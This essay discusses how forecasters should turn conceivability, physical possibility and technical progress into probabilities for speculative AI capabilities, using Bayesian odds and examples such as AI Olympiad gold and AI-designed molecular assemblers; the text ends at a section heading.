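# When a Speculative AI Capability Deserves a Real Probability: Conceivability, Technical Progress and Bayesian Forecasting

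## Kinds of possibility and how evidence changes a probability

A speculative AI capability is something that no AI system can do yet but that someone thinks a future system might do. People describe such capabilities much faster than engineers could build them. Most never arrive, though a few have arrived within years of experts calling them very unlikely. Governments, companies and researchers cannot prepare for all of them, so they need a way to pick out the live possibilities, the ones probable enough that they should affect plans. Philosophers have distinguished several senses of "possible" that help with this, and probability theory gives a rule for how much a piece of evidence should change an opinion.

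To forecast a capability, one has to define it precisely enough that people can later check whether a system has it. In February 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about whether an AI would win gold by the end of 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his own estimate as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%, for a system built before the contest and working under its time limits. Yudkowsky rejected a further condition, that the developers publish the system's code before the first day, because a system could fail to meet this condition and still have the ability in question. The estimates depended a good deal on the wording. Christiano gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving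 the contest's hardest problem, and guessed about 20% for a bronze or silver medal.

In a large tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute that year, superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) gave the same event a 2.3% chance and experts in the field gave it 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025.

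The other example, an AI that designs a working molecular assembler, is still unresolved. An assembler is a machine that steers reactive molecules into chosen positions so that they bond where the design requires. A checkable version of the claim would be that people build a device from an AI system's design, and the device makes a specified object of many parts, each bonded in its planned place. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), an overview written to guide charitable funding, reported no scientific consensus that this kind of manufacturing is feasible even in principle, and no generally accepted proof or refutation.

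Experimenters have since made some progress. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) pressed a molecule carrying two carbon atoms against a prepared spot on a silicon chip, then drew it back, leaving the pair bonded there. Working at four degrees above absolute zero, they arranged nine pairs in an X and extended some pairs into chains of four atoms. Between 84% and 97% of attempts gave the intended result, depending on the operation. This is impressive chemistry, but it is a long way from an assembler. Placing a single pair worked 93% of the time. If every step had that success rate and nothing corrected the mistakes, a structure needing 100 steps would come out right about once in 1,400 attempts.

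As for the AI half of the example, K. Eric Drexler, who proposed such machines in the 1980s, thinks AI tools for designing proteins have made one route promising again after forty years of disappointing results. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he expects AI to set the pace of design but acknowledges that the chain of developments still needed "remains long".

### From imaginable to built

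Someone who calls an assembler "possible" could mean several things. The weakest is that it is conceivable, meaning that a person can imagine or describe it without an evident contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) reports the philosopher Stephen Yablo's definition, under which a claim is conceivable for someone if they can imagine a world that they take to make the claim true. They may be wrong that it does, because they may have missed something.

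Logical possibility is consistency with the laws of logic, and conceivability does not guarantee it. Imagine a program that can examine any program and always report correctly whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Nothing in the description looks wrong, but an argument that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 shows that no such program can exist. If it did, someone could write a second program that asks the checker whether the second program will stop, and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about the second program, which contradicts the description of it as always correct.

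Something is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature, whether or not anyone could bring it about. A spacecraft that travels faster than light involves no contradiction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) uses faster-than-light travel as its example of something the laws of nature exclude. Philosophers commonly draw these kinds of possibility as nested ovals, with physical possibility inside logical possibility and a disputed third kind, metaphysical possibility, between them. Technology forecasters can mostly ignore metaphysical possibility because they care about physical possibility and the narrower kinds within it.

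Technical feasibility is the existence of a route by which people with realistic resources could build the thing. The assembler shows how much this requirement adds. A US National Research Council committee examined Drexler's proposals and accepted, in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), that chemists could model the required parts on a computer. But the tools for making those parts did not exist, and modelling a structure to show that it would be stable "does not tell one how to build it". The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket, and to studies of space elevators hung from carbon-nanotube cables. Both began as calculations about machines that no one could yet make, but rockets reached space within decades and nobody has built a space elevator.

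A feasible machine may still not be built by a given date. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine No. 2, a mechanical calculator of 8,000 parts, between 1847 and 1849, but never built it. The Science Museum in London began building one from his drawings in 1985, using no more precision than Babbage's own workshops could have achieved. The project went through funding crises and took seventeen years, and the finished engine works as he intended. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* attributes the nineteenth-century failure as much to politics, economics and personalities as to technology. The probability that a machine will exist by a given date therefore depends on budgets and people as well as technology, and it cannot be higher than the probability that the machine is feasible.

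Epistemic possibility depends on what somebody knows, so it does not fit anywhere in this sequence. A claim is epistemically possible for a person or community if, for all they know, it may be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* illustrates the difference with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For someone who does not know whether the conjecture holds, it may be true and it may be false, although one of these is mathematically impossible. So something that might happen, for all anyone knows, could still turn out to be inconsistent.

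It is less clear how much a person has to investigate before saying "it might". The philosopher Ian Hacking imagined the mate of a salvage ship who misreads an old log and announces that a wreck may lie in a certain bay. Nobody aboard knows otherwise, but a careful reading of the log would have put the wreck at least thirty miles further south. Many people judge that the mate spoke falsely. If they are right, a forecaster who has skipped an obvious check cannot claim even this modest kind of possibility.

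Some philosophers use a stricter definition, under which a claim is epistemically possible only if it has a non-negligible probability on the total evidence. *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (Katzav, 2023) contrasts this with the more common definition, which requires only that nobody knows the claim to be false. The common definition is more useful for forecasting, because under the stricter one, calling a claim possible comes close to saying that it deserves a real probability. An assembler designed by an AI is epistemically possible in the common sense, but deciding whether it is a live possibility requires estimating its probability.

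### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let H be the claim that a capability will arrive by some date, and E a piece of evidence. The prior is the probability of H before one counts E, and the posterior is the probability after. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same rule holds for the denial of H, with "not-H" in place of H throughout. Divide the first equation by the second, and P(E) cancels:

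P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

The fractions at either end are odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial, so a probability of 1 in 100 becomes odds of 1 to 99. The fraction in the middle is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of H, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. Evidence that is equally probable either way leaves the probability unchanged, however vivid it is.

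Christiano used this arithmetic to work out in advance what the Olympiad result would show about the two forecasters. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% and Christiano put it at 8%, so a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky's view by a ratio of 2. No gold would favour Christiano's by 92 to 84, or about 1.1. Christiano also withdrew a suggestion that observers should literally double the weight they gave to Yudkowsky, because neither man had thought about the question very carefully. He was right to withdraw it, since the ratio of 2 compares two numbers produced in a few hours, which may not represent the forecasters' deeper views well.

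Likelihood ratios can be multiplied if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both given that H is true and given that H is false. Two such pieces with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 100. Three demonstrations of the same method by the same laboratory are far from independent, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

The rule also runs backwards. Suppose a planner will act on any prospect whose probability reaches a threshold t, and the prior is p. Then the evidence has to supply

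required likelihood ratio = threshold odds / prior odds = [t / (1 − t)] / [p / (1 − p)]

When both probabilities are small, this is close to t divided by p. To get from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the odds must rise from 1:9,999 to 1:99, which takes a ratio of 9,999/99, or 101. Getting from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 takes a ratio of about 10,000.

| Prior | Ratio needed to reach 1% | To reach 10% | To reach 50% |
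|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 111 | 999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 | 1,111 | 9,999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,101 | 111,111 | 999,999 |

Few demonstrations have a likelihood ratio as high as 100. Since no probability exceeds 1, such evidence must have at most a 1% chance of appearing if the capability is not coming. Suppose, with invented figures, that carbon-placement results like those of Cowie and colleagues had a 90% chance of appearing by 2026 if people will build an assembler by 2050, and a 30% chance if they won't. The ratio is then 3, which raises a prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000.

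People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether to plan for an assembler, and the formula shows where. They may start from different priors. If one person starts at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand before either has looked at any experiments. They may also assign different ratios to the same evidence, such as a fruitless search for physical obstacles or several years of steadily better results. Or they may agree on the posterior but set different thresholds for action, because the threshold depends on what is at stake and what preparing would cost. People arguing about speculative technology often switch between these disagreements without noticing.

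### Why the prior should not be zero

A Bayesian, someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them by the rule above, has a strong reason never to start from zero. Prior odds of zero stay zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio, so a forecaster who started there would have to keep denying that an assembler existed even while watching one work. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point in logarithms. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 corresponds to infinite log odds, and moving there from any finite log odds would take infinitely strong evidence.

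The statistician Dennis Lindley named the resulting advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* says to assign a probability of 0 only to what logic can show to be false, and 1 only to what logic can show to be true. We can therefore assign 0 to Turing's impossible checker, but not to the assembler or the faster-than-light ship, since physicists could be wrong about the laws of nature.

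That last case shows that the rule sets no minimum probability. One in a million and one in a million million million both satisfy it, though the two have very different implications for planning. The rule could not set a high minimum for everything imaginable, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to at most 1. If inventors sketch a million designs for an assembler and only one can be the first to work, the average design has at most a one in a million chance of being first. The rule also applies to both sides of a question, so someone who cites it to give the assembler a nonzero probability must also give one to the possibility that no assembler will ever work. Following the rule keeps a forecaster able to learn from future evidence.

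There are four main views on when a speculative technology deserves more than a token non-zero probability. The most sceptical view is that being able to imagine a technology is almost no evidence that anyone will build it, and its probability should stay tiny until there is other evidence. Others think it is enough that the laws of nature permit the technology and nobody knows of a physical obstacle. A third group takes the starting probability from a reference class, a set of comparable past technologies, by counting how many of them arrived and how long they took. Finally, some researchers would give only a range of probabilities, or a list of outcomes that present knowledge does not exclude.

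## The view that being able to imagine a technology shows almost nothing

David Hume endorsed the maxim that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". People can picture a golden mountain, for example, so he concluded that one might exist. Dohrn's *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* quotes the passage as a classic statement of the idea that imagination is a guide to possibility. If Hume was right, anyone who can picture an AI designing a molecular assembler has learned that such an AI is possible. Later philosophers have found it much harder to say when imagination is a reliable guide, and some think it is reliable only for matters close to everyday life.

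### What it takes to imagine a machine

On Yablo's 1993 account, conceiving of something means imagining a world that one takes to make the claim true, not just forming a mental picture. The imagined world doesn't need every detail filled in. For example, someone can imagine a tiger with a definite number of stripes without counting them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yablo compares conceiving with seeing. Both can mislead, but he thinks both justify a belief until there is a reason to doubt it. He admits that we understand the errors of eyesight much better than the errors of imagination.

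The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a scenario is possible, in at least one sense, if it meets a stricter standard of conceivability. We must be able to imagine it coherently, not merely fail to rule it out. People can fail to see anything wrong with water that contains no hydrogen simply because they don't know that water is H2O. The scenario must also be ideally conceivable, which means that no amount of further reasoning would undermine it, rather than just seem conceivable at first sight.

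Nobody is an ideal reasoner, and Bueno and Shalkowski (2023) object in *Modal Epistemology for Modalists* that this sort of conceiving is too idealised for people like us to use. Turing's impossible program-checker is an example. It seems conceivable at first sight and fails on ideal reflection, but before anyone had found the proof, a person imagining the checker could not have told that it would fail.

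The philosopher Peter van Inwagen accepts that people know a good deal about what is possible in matters close to ordinary life, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left or that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. He denies that they have such knowledge about matters remote from ordinary life. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"*, a summary of his 1998 paper, explains his comparison with judging distances by eye. People judge the distance of nearby objects well, and in prescientific times this success made them confident about how far away the sun and stars were, but they were badly wrong.

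Van Inwagen mainly argues that imagining something requires detail, and his best example is transparent iron. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri quote the passage at length in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*. In the imagined scene, a new Nobel laureate thanks the supporters of a long and discouraging quest for transparent iron, then shows a cheering crowd something that looks like a lump of glass. Van Inwagen says that imagining this scene does not amount to imagining transparent iron, because the lump might not be iron. The scene would look the same if some scientists were staging a mock ceremony as a joke. To imagine transparent iron, a person would have to work at the level of detail that physicists need when they try to explain superconductivity.

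He makes the same demand of anyone who says that a cow could be naturally purple. That person should have asked whether a suitable purple pigment exists, and whether the genes for making it and placing it in the coat would fit into DNA that was still a cow's.

Many pictures of future technology are like the Nobel speech. Someone imagines a design appearing on a screen, a machine on a bench making objects to order, and astonished visitors. These details describe what people would see and do if an assembler existed. They don't explain how the machine would grip a reactive molecule, or why the molecule would detach from the tool at the right moment.

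Van Inwagen's demand can seem excessive. The philosopher Heimir Geirsson pointed out that nobody can describe the molecular structure of the table in its new position either, so the argument could rule out everyday knowledge as well. He also thinks we know that a record player with no background noise is possible, although hardly anyone could explain how it would work. In his view, imagining something always gives some justification for believing it possible, and the justification grows as the person fills in relevant details.

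*Van Inwagen's modal skepticism* (Hawke 2011) defends van Inwagen against an objection of this kind. According to Dohrn, Hawke would let people establish a doubtful possibility by deriving it from several less controversial ones, each supported by its similarity to something actual. Dohrn replies that the combination may be impossible even if each part is possible. This problem is familiar in engineering. An assembler, for example, needs a single tool tip that is sticky enough to pick up a molecule but can also release it cleanly, and this may be impossible even if separate tips could do each job.

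Dohrn's solution is to ask how far existing things can stand in for the details that a person leaves out. People have moved many tables without the molecules causing problems, so nobody needs to describe the molecules of this one. The silent record player is harder, but engineers understand sound waves and can already suppress some of them. For the purple cow, the nearest precedent Dohrn found was the mandrill, a primate with patches of skin from bright red to blue. He thinks mandrills should raise one's confidence that purple cows are possible, though not enough to settle the question. This seems a better answer than Geirsson's or van Inwagen's because it explains why the record player is less certain than the table without making both unknowable.

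Another problem with van Inwagen's argument is that it assumes a claim is possible only if it is true in some "possible world", a complete way things could have been. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri doubt that such worlds exist, but they defend a weaker thesis that they think is strong enough to support his practical advice about arguments that start from remote possibilities.

The philosophical debate about conceivability is mostly about metaphysical possibility, which is a weaker condition than technical feasibility. Transparent iron might be metaphysically possible because the laws of physics could have been different, but that wouldn't help anyone make it. Even if Yablo and Chalmers are right, someone who has conceived of an assembler in the way they require still has to show that the actual laws allow it and that engineers have a way to build it.

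However, van Inwagen asks whether people can know, or reasonably believe, that something is possible. A forecaster who gives a machine a 3% chance claims much less. Even if imagining a machine doesn't provide knowledge that it is possible, it could still deserve some weight in a forecast. How much depends on how often people can imagine machines that turn out to be infeasible.

### What existing things can show

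The philosopher Sonia Roca-Royes has developed an account of possibility that gives imagination a much smaller role. Her basic idea, set out in *Similarity and Possibility* in 2017, is that we learn what could happen to one thing from what has happened to others like it. She knows that the unbroken wooden table in her office can break, because she once had another just like it, and that one broke. The reasoning goes like this:

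1. The old table broke, so it was possible for it to break.
2. Objects made in similar ways from the same sort of material are liable to similar effects.
3. The new table resembles the old one in these respects.
4. So the new table can break too.

She calls the old table an epistemic counterpart of the new one. Similarly, a person who has survived a six-hour cardiac arrest shows that other people could survive one.

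The resemblance has to be relevant to the possibility in question. Roca-Royes (2023), in *Inductive Knowability of the Modal*, gives an example where it is not. Her neighbour is human and grew from a particular sperm and egg. Malala Yousafzai is also human, but it does not follow that Malala could have grown from that sperm and egg. Being human is no guide to which particular origins a human could have had. Roca-Royes calls a shared feature that does support the inference an "epistemic anchor".

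Technology forecasters can make the same mistake. Computers have beaten the world's best chess players, but this is not enough to show that another task is feasible just because it would also be done on a computer. It would be stronger evidence if the task shared a more specific feature that explains the success at chess, such as how easily a program can check whether it has won. Roca-Royes also holds, in Dohrn's summary of her principles, that the fewer actual cases we have, the more specific the shared features must be.

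An assembler has several partial counterparts. All living things have ribosomes, molecular structures that join amino acids into proteins in an order set by genetic instructions. Ribosomes show that machines can build molecules to a plan, but they make flexible chains in water, which is very different from placing carbon atoms in a rigid structure. The nine pairs of carbon atoms that Cowie and colleagues arranged on silicon are a closer match for the individual operation, but a poor match for a machine that performs it many thousands of times. Each precedent makes part of the description more credible, and Dohrn's point about combinations applies again.

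In 2022, the obvious precedent for an AI winning gold at the Olympiad was the teenagers who do it every year. Their wins show that a physical system can do it within the time limits and on very little power. But people could reasonably doubt whether a brain is a relevant counterpart of a computer program. A program that had solved easier competition problems would have been a better guide to what the next program could do.

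An existing system has this evidential weight because all of its details are settled. It obeys every law of nature, including any that physicists have yet to discover, and its parts work together, even if the person examining it doesn't know how. An imagined machine has only the details its inventor thought of, and something the inventor left out may prevent it from working.

Roca-Royes thinks we can't yet tell whether transparent iron is possible because our current evidence gives us nothing to base a judgment on, and she argues that more evidence can overcome some limits of this kind. If physicists made a closely related metal transparent, we would have some reason to think iron could be made transparent too. On this account, a forecaster should raise the probability of a speculative machine when somebody builds something relevantly similar, but should change it little in response to another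 vivid description of the original idea.

The weak point is the word "relevantly", because Roca-Royes has worked out which similarities matter for particular examples but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, has not given a full general account. Bueno and Shalkowski deny that similarity is a reliable sign of possibility. They think people reason from what they know about the properties of particular things. For example, we can tell from the properties of wood and elephants that Ernest Hemingway's writing table would have broken if a 26,000-pound elephant had sat on it, without knowing of an earlier table that broke the same way.

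If Bueno and Shalkowski are right, forecasters can sometimes use knowledge of materials to assess a machine that has no close precedent. In practice the two approaches overlap considerably, since judging whether the carbon experiments are a relevant precedent for an assembler takes knowledge of chemistry. Both also rely on facts about actual things and give no weight to how easily we can picture the result.

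### From "if" to "then"

The sceptical view has had its greatest influence through critics of how others discussed the future. In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, criticised ethicists who wrote about nanotechnology and human enhancement. He noticed a common kind of sentence that begins with something that might be invented and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. By the end of the sentence, the writer is treating a merely possible invention as one that is on its way.

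One of Nordmann's examples is molecular manufacturing. If people could achieve it within 20 to 50 years, the argument goes, then we need to prepare for global abundance and reorganise our economies. Another example concerns ageing. It is legitimate to say that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But Nordmann found that this had turned into the claim that people who object to the research today are accomplices to murder, however remote its chances of success. He also quotes a newspaper article that used the existence of wilder predictions to support a milder one. It called a forecast of routine brain implants "anything but" far-fetched because it was the most conservative of several scenarios then in circulation.

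Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where politicians and the public first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. He thinks speculative ethics skips the first step and tends to assume that engineers can build whatever the laws of nature do not forbid. He also argues that ethical concern is scarce, so people who spend time on incredible futures have less for technologies that are already changing the world.

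In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked the psychologist Steven Pinker about the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will set off runaway technological change. He replied that being able to visualise a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. As examples, he gave domed cities and jet-pack commuting, which people imagined when he was a child but which had never arrived.

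Pinker's principle and his examples support different conclusions. The principle implies that imagining jet-pack commuting should not change its probability. The examples suggest that the probability was low to begin with, but they are weak evidence for this because he chose them from the failures. Someone else could have listed Moon rockets and video calls. A sceptic who thinks an assembler is extremely unlikely needs a separate argument for a low prior, because the principle counts as much against people who cannot picture an assembler working as it does against optimists.

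The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in *NanoEthics* in 2008. She argued that avoiding speculation is a poor way to protect scarce ethical attention. The attention a prospect deserves depends on its stakes as well as its likelihood, so an improbable development with enormous consequences may deserve more than a probable one that hardly matters. The philosopher Armin Grunwald later offered a more limited defence of speculation. He agreed with Nordmann that remote visions are a bad basis for practical ethical advice, but thought that exploring them could clarify the concepts and assumptions people bring to new technology.

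Roache is right about attention, and her point is compatible with Pinker's. High stakes can make a small probability matter more without making it larger. A planner can also avoid Nordmann's fault by keeping the claim conditional and stating how likely the condition is. Someone who gives molecular manufacturing by 2050 a 1 in 1,000 chance, and thinks a cheap study of its effects would be worthwhile even at those odds, is not treating a hypothesis as a fact. Nordmann's complaint would apply if the study then left out the probability and described the assembler as something that will arrive.

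Nordmann's treatment of AI is less convincing. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that ruling out human-level artificial intelligence by 2050 would be a big assumption. Nordmann reads this as inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty. The quoted passage partly supports that reading, since it calls the two opposite assumptions equally unwarranted. But Bostrom concludes only that people should therefore consider the possibility of human-level AI by that date, and the passage gives no number.

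In 2007 Nordmann called the prospect of intelligent machines "incredible". Few people who follow AI would use that word now, but most of them changed their minds because of what AI systems could do. People had already been imagining intelligent machines for decades. The change therefore counts against Nordmann's confidence that the technology was remote, but does little to weaken his objection to treating imagination as evidence.

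### The likelihood ratio of a picture

Bueno and Shalkowski argue that imagination lacks the statistical relevance that evidence needs. Scratching behind the skirting board and vanished cheese are evidence of a mouse because they turn up more often when there is one. Likewise, a feeling that something is possible is evidence only if such feelings are more common when the thing really is possible. Agreement doesn't help if everyone is relying on the same sort of feeling. In the thirteenth century, nearly everybody thought it obvious that the Earth stood still, and no observation then available contradicted them.

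People can picture a faster-than-light ship about as easily as a fast train. They are therefore highly likely to be able to imagine a machine whether or not it is feasible, so the Bayesian likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Mathematics provides an especially clear example. The philosopher Peter Kung, whom Dohrn quotes, can imagine receiving a medal for proving Goldbach's conjecture, and he can also imagine disproving it. The conjecture cannot be both true and false, so one of these scenes is impossible. Since both are equally easy to imagine, imagining them is no evidence about whether the conjecture is true.

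There is also a selection effect. Forecasters only consider capabilities that somebody has already thought of. For those capabilities, E has a probability of 1 whether or not they are feasible, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

A sceptic should allow that trying to imagine a machine and finding no contradiction makes it more likely to be feasible, though perhaps only slightly. This follows because finding a contradiction would have counted heavily against it. Suppose that a few minutes' thought exposes a contradiction in 5% of infeasible machines and in none of the feasible ones. Finding no contradiction then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, in favour of feasibility, which raises a prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 1.05 in 10,000.

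An imaginative exercise is stronger evidence when it rules out more of the infeasible machines. The ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the share of infeasible machines that pass the test, so a ratio of 10 requires a test that eliminates at least 90% of them. Van Inwagen's demand for detail makes sense because detail gives an infeasible machine more opportunities to fail.

### Does a detailed design earn more?

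A design that specifies the parts, the forces on them and the energy they need can fail a technical review in many ways, whereas a picture of an assembler on a bench gives reviewers nothing to check. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of designs for feasible machines and 20% of designs for infeasible ones would survive review by competent, hostile critics. Surviving review would then have a likelihood ratio of 4, compared with 1.05 for the picture. That is much stronger evidence, but it would still raise a prior of 1 in 10,000 only to about 4 in 10,000.

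A design gains credibility by surviving criticism rather than by being detailed. Each added detail is one more thing that has to be right, so it lowers the probability that a machine will match the description exactly. A long and vivid account of an assembler can still feel more believable than a short one, for no good reason. A design that survives criticism supports the broader claim that some machine of that kind would work. If its critics lacked the knowledge to find the flaws, or hardly looked, infeasible designs would survive almost as often as feasible ones, and the likelihood ratio would fall back towards 1.

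Drexler's exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to analyse machines that nobody can yet make, bears mainly on whether the laws of nature allow an assembler, rather than on whether people will build one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the laws of nature allow it, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will build one by 2050 if so. The overall probability is 1 in 2,000. If a design then survives thorough criticism and the forecaster raises the first figure to 90%, the overall probability rises to only 1.8 in 2,000. Even complete certainty about the physics would only double the original probability, because most of the doubt is about whether people will build an assembler by 2050.

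A design is stronger evidence that a technology will arrive if it also explains how to build it. Babbage's engine needed only parts that the workshops of his day could make. A comparable plan for a molecular assembler would start from tools that laboratories already have and give each operation in order, with its error rate, so that experimenters could test the early steps. Human medallists had already shown that solving Olympiad problems is physically possible, so forecasters did not need a design to establish that. In 2022, nearly all of the uncertainty was about whether researchers would find a way for AI to do it by 2025.

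## The view that having no known physical obstacle is enough

In December 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman told an audience at the California Institute of Technology that, as far as he could see, physics did "not speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom". He thought nobody had done it yet because people are too big. Many people who take speculative technology seriously reason the same way. They think a machine deserves a real probability if the known laws of nature allow it and nobody can name an obstacle, and that anyone who disagrees should say what would go wrong.

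In the printed talk *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), Feynman supported his optimism with calculations. He estimated that all the world's books held about 10^15 bits of information, which at 100 atoms per bit would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. The allowance was cautious, since DNA uses about 50 atoms per bit. He left out chemically unstable arrangements, and he pointed out that he was not inventing anti-gravity, which could work only if physicists were wrong about the laws of physics. Near the end, he called control at the atomic level a development that he thought "cannot be avoided", but none of his calculations supports that prediction.

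The physicist David Deutsch turned this attitude into a general principle. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people could achieve any physical transformation that the laws of nature don't forbid, given the right knowledge. He reasons that if people could never achieve a transformation however much they knew, that would be a testable regularity in nature, and therefore itself a law.

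If Deutsch is right, people could eventually learn to build any assembler that is physically possible. But a forecaster also has to estimate when they will learn. It may take people ten years or ten thousand, and they may never try very hard. Deutsch himself holds that nobody can predict what people will come to know. So even if his principle is true, the probability of an assembler by 2050 could be close to zero.

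### Exploratory engineering

Drexler wanted to use exploratory engineering to draw more definite conclusions about particular machines. In *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing*, the historian McCray (2015) applies the term to Drexler's early work on solar sails, thin reflective sheets that sunlight pushes through space.

Drexler starts from physics that nobody seriously disputes. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his favourite example. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the expertise or metalworking techniques to build a large space vehicle. But physicists understood rocket propulsion, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of a big aluminium structure fairly well. That was enough for those who studied the question to be confident that a multistage rocket could reach orbit.

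The engineer then chooses a design that is easy to analyse and gives it wide safety margins. Consider the arm of an assembler, which heat will cause to shake. If the arm behaves like a spring, the typical size of the shaking is

σ = √(kT / s)

where T is the absolute temperature, s is the arm's stiffness and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.02 nanometres. Drexler, in *Nanosystems*, his technical book of 1992, spends a chapter on uncertainty of this kind. Among the capabilities he claims there is positioning molecules to about 0.1 nanometres. If the engineer has overestimated the stiffness by a factor of two, the shaking rises only to about 0.03 nanometres, which is still well inside the target. An error that large would ruin a precise prediction of the arm's motion, but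 the design can absorb it.

If the crude design would work, it sets a lower bound on what later engineers can do, and they can probably do better with something nobody has thought of yet. Drexler attaches no date to this bound. *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, quotes him as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" and distinguishing this from forecasts of what people will do. He also told Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, that *Nanosystems* aimed to make a conservative case for feasibility in principle, with a limited range of materials and uses.

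Freitas and Merkle (2004), two supporters of molecular manufacturing, concede in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that some part of a preliminary design will almost certainly prove unworkable. How much this matters depends on whether another part could do the same job. Safety margins protect a design against inaccurate estimates, but they do little if the engineer has left out an effect. For example, a stiffer arm won't help if the molecule bonds to the wrong atom. The chemist Richard Smalley's dispute with Drexler was largely about problems of this sort.

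Another difficulty is that some machines may be too complex to analyse on paper before anyone builds them. Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with Uncertainty*, quote a remark from *The Economist* that engineers will not know how to make nanomachines until they start building them. They connect it with the mathematician John von Neumann's conjecture that, beyond some level of complexity, an object is simpler than any description of what it can do. Drexler's designs avoid some of this difficulty because stiff parts that repeat simple motions are about as predictable as molecular machinery can be, but his answer is more convincing for a single arm than for a factory with billions of them.

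The research group Epoch AI wants to apply the method to what advanced AI could build. Its paper *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) discusses the claim that, within a year or two of AI taking over AI research, the world would have molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how capable the AIs might be, but hardly at all about how hard these technologies would be to build. The paper's headline example is the Dyson sphere, a vast array of collectors around a star that would capture most of its energy.

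Epoch AI proposes that researchers define one technology concretely and state their assumptions about the AI workers, such as how many there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. Researchers should then estimate how long the work would take or what resources it would need. Its most fully defined example is an interstellar probe that lands in a new star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onwards. Epoch AI could find only one public analysis that did all this, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks.

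To show that such work can succeed, Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovsky, whose calculations came 41 years before a rocket reached space, and Arthur C. Clarke, who was about 19 years early with communications satellites. Solar sails are another success. McCray was writing just before the first test flight of one called LightSail. But Epoch AI admits that it selected its examples and that including the failures might make the record look much worse. A forecaster can't work out from a handful of successes what share of such designs people eventually built.

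Drexler wanted to show that a machine could exist, whereas Epoch AI is asking how long AI workers would need to develop the technology. An estimate of that time has to allow for failed experiments and for building equipment. It seems safe to infer that if a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop molecular nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too, even if nobody can model how. The reverse doesn't follow, because smarter AIs might solve a problem that the expert-level ones couldn't.

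### What birds and brains prove

The simplest way to show that nature permits something is to point to an existing example, or existence proof, as with the Olympiad's human medallists. Birds were an existence proof for powered flight, and brains are one for intelligence. But an existence proof covers only what the example does, so birds did not prove that an aircraft could carry 300 people or fly faster than sound.

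A working example does not prove that a very different mechanism would work, so ribosomes are only a partial precedent for an assembler. The physicist Richard Jones, a critic of Drexler, accepts in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that people will be able to make devices that operate at the level of single molecules, because cells already contain them. But a speaker in *NanoDebate* (2005), a published debate, denies that cells prove Drexler's stiff machines would work, since biological machines are floppy and the molecules around them constantly jostle them.

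The claim that machines can achieve a capability beyond anything in nature needs more support than natural examples can give. Engineers could provide that support for flight because they had a theory of lift and drag that applied to sizes and speeds no bird had reached. There is no comparable theory of intelligence, so anyone who expects machines to go far beyond the human level needs another reason.

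### Chalmers on human-level AI and beyond

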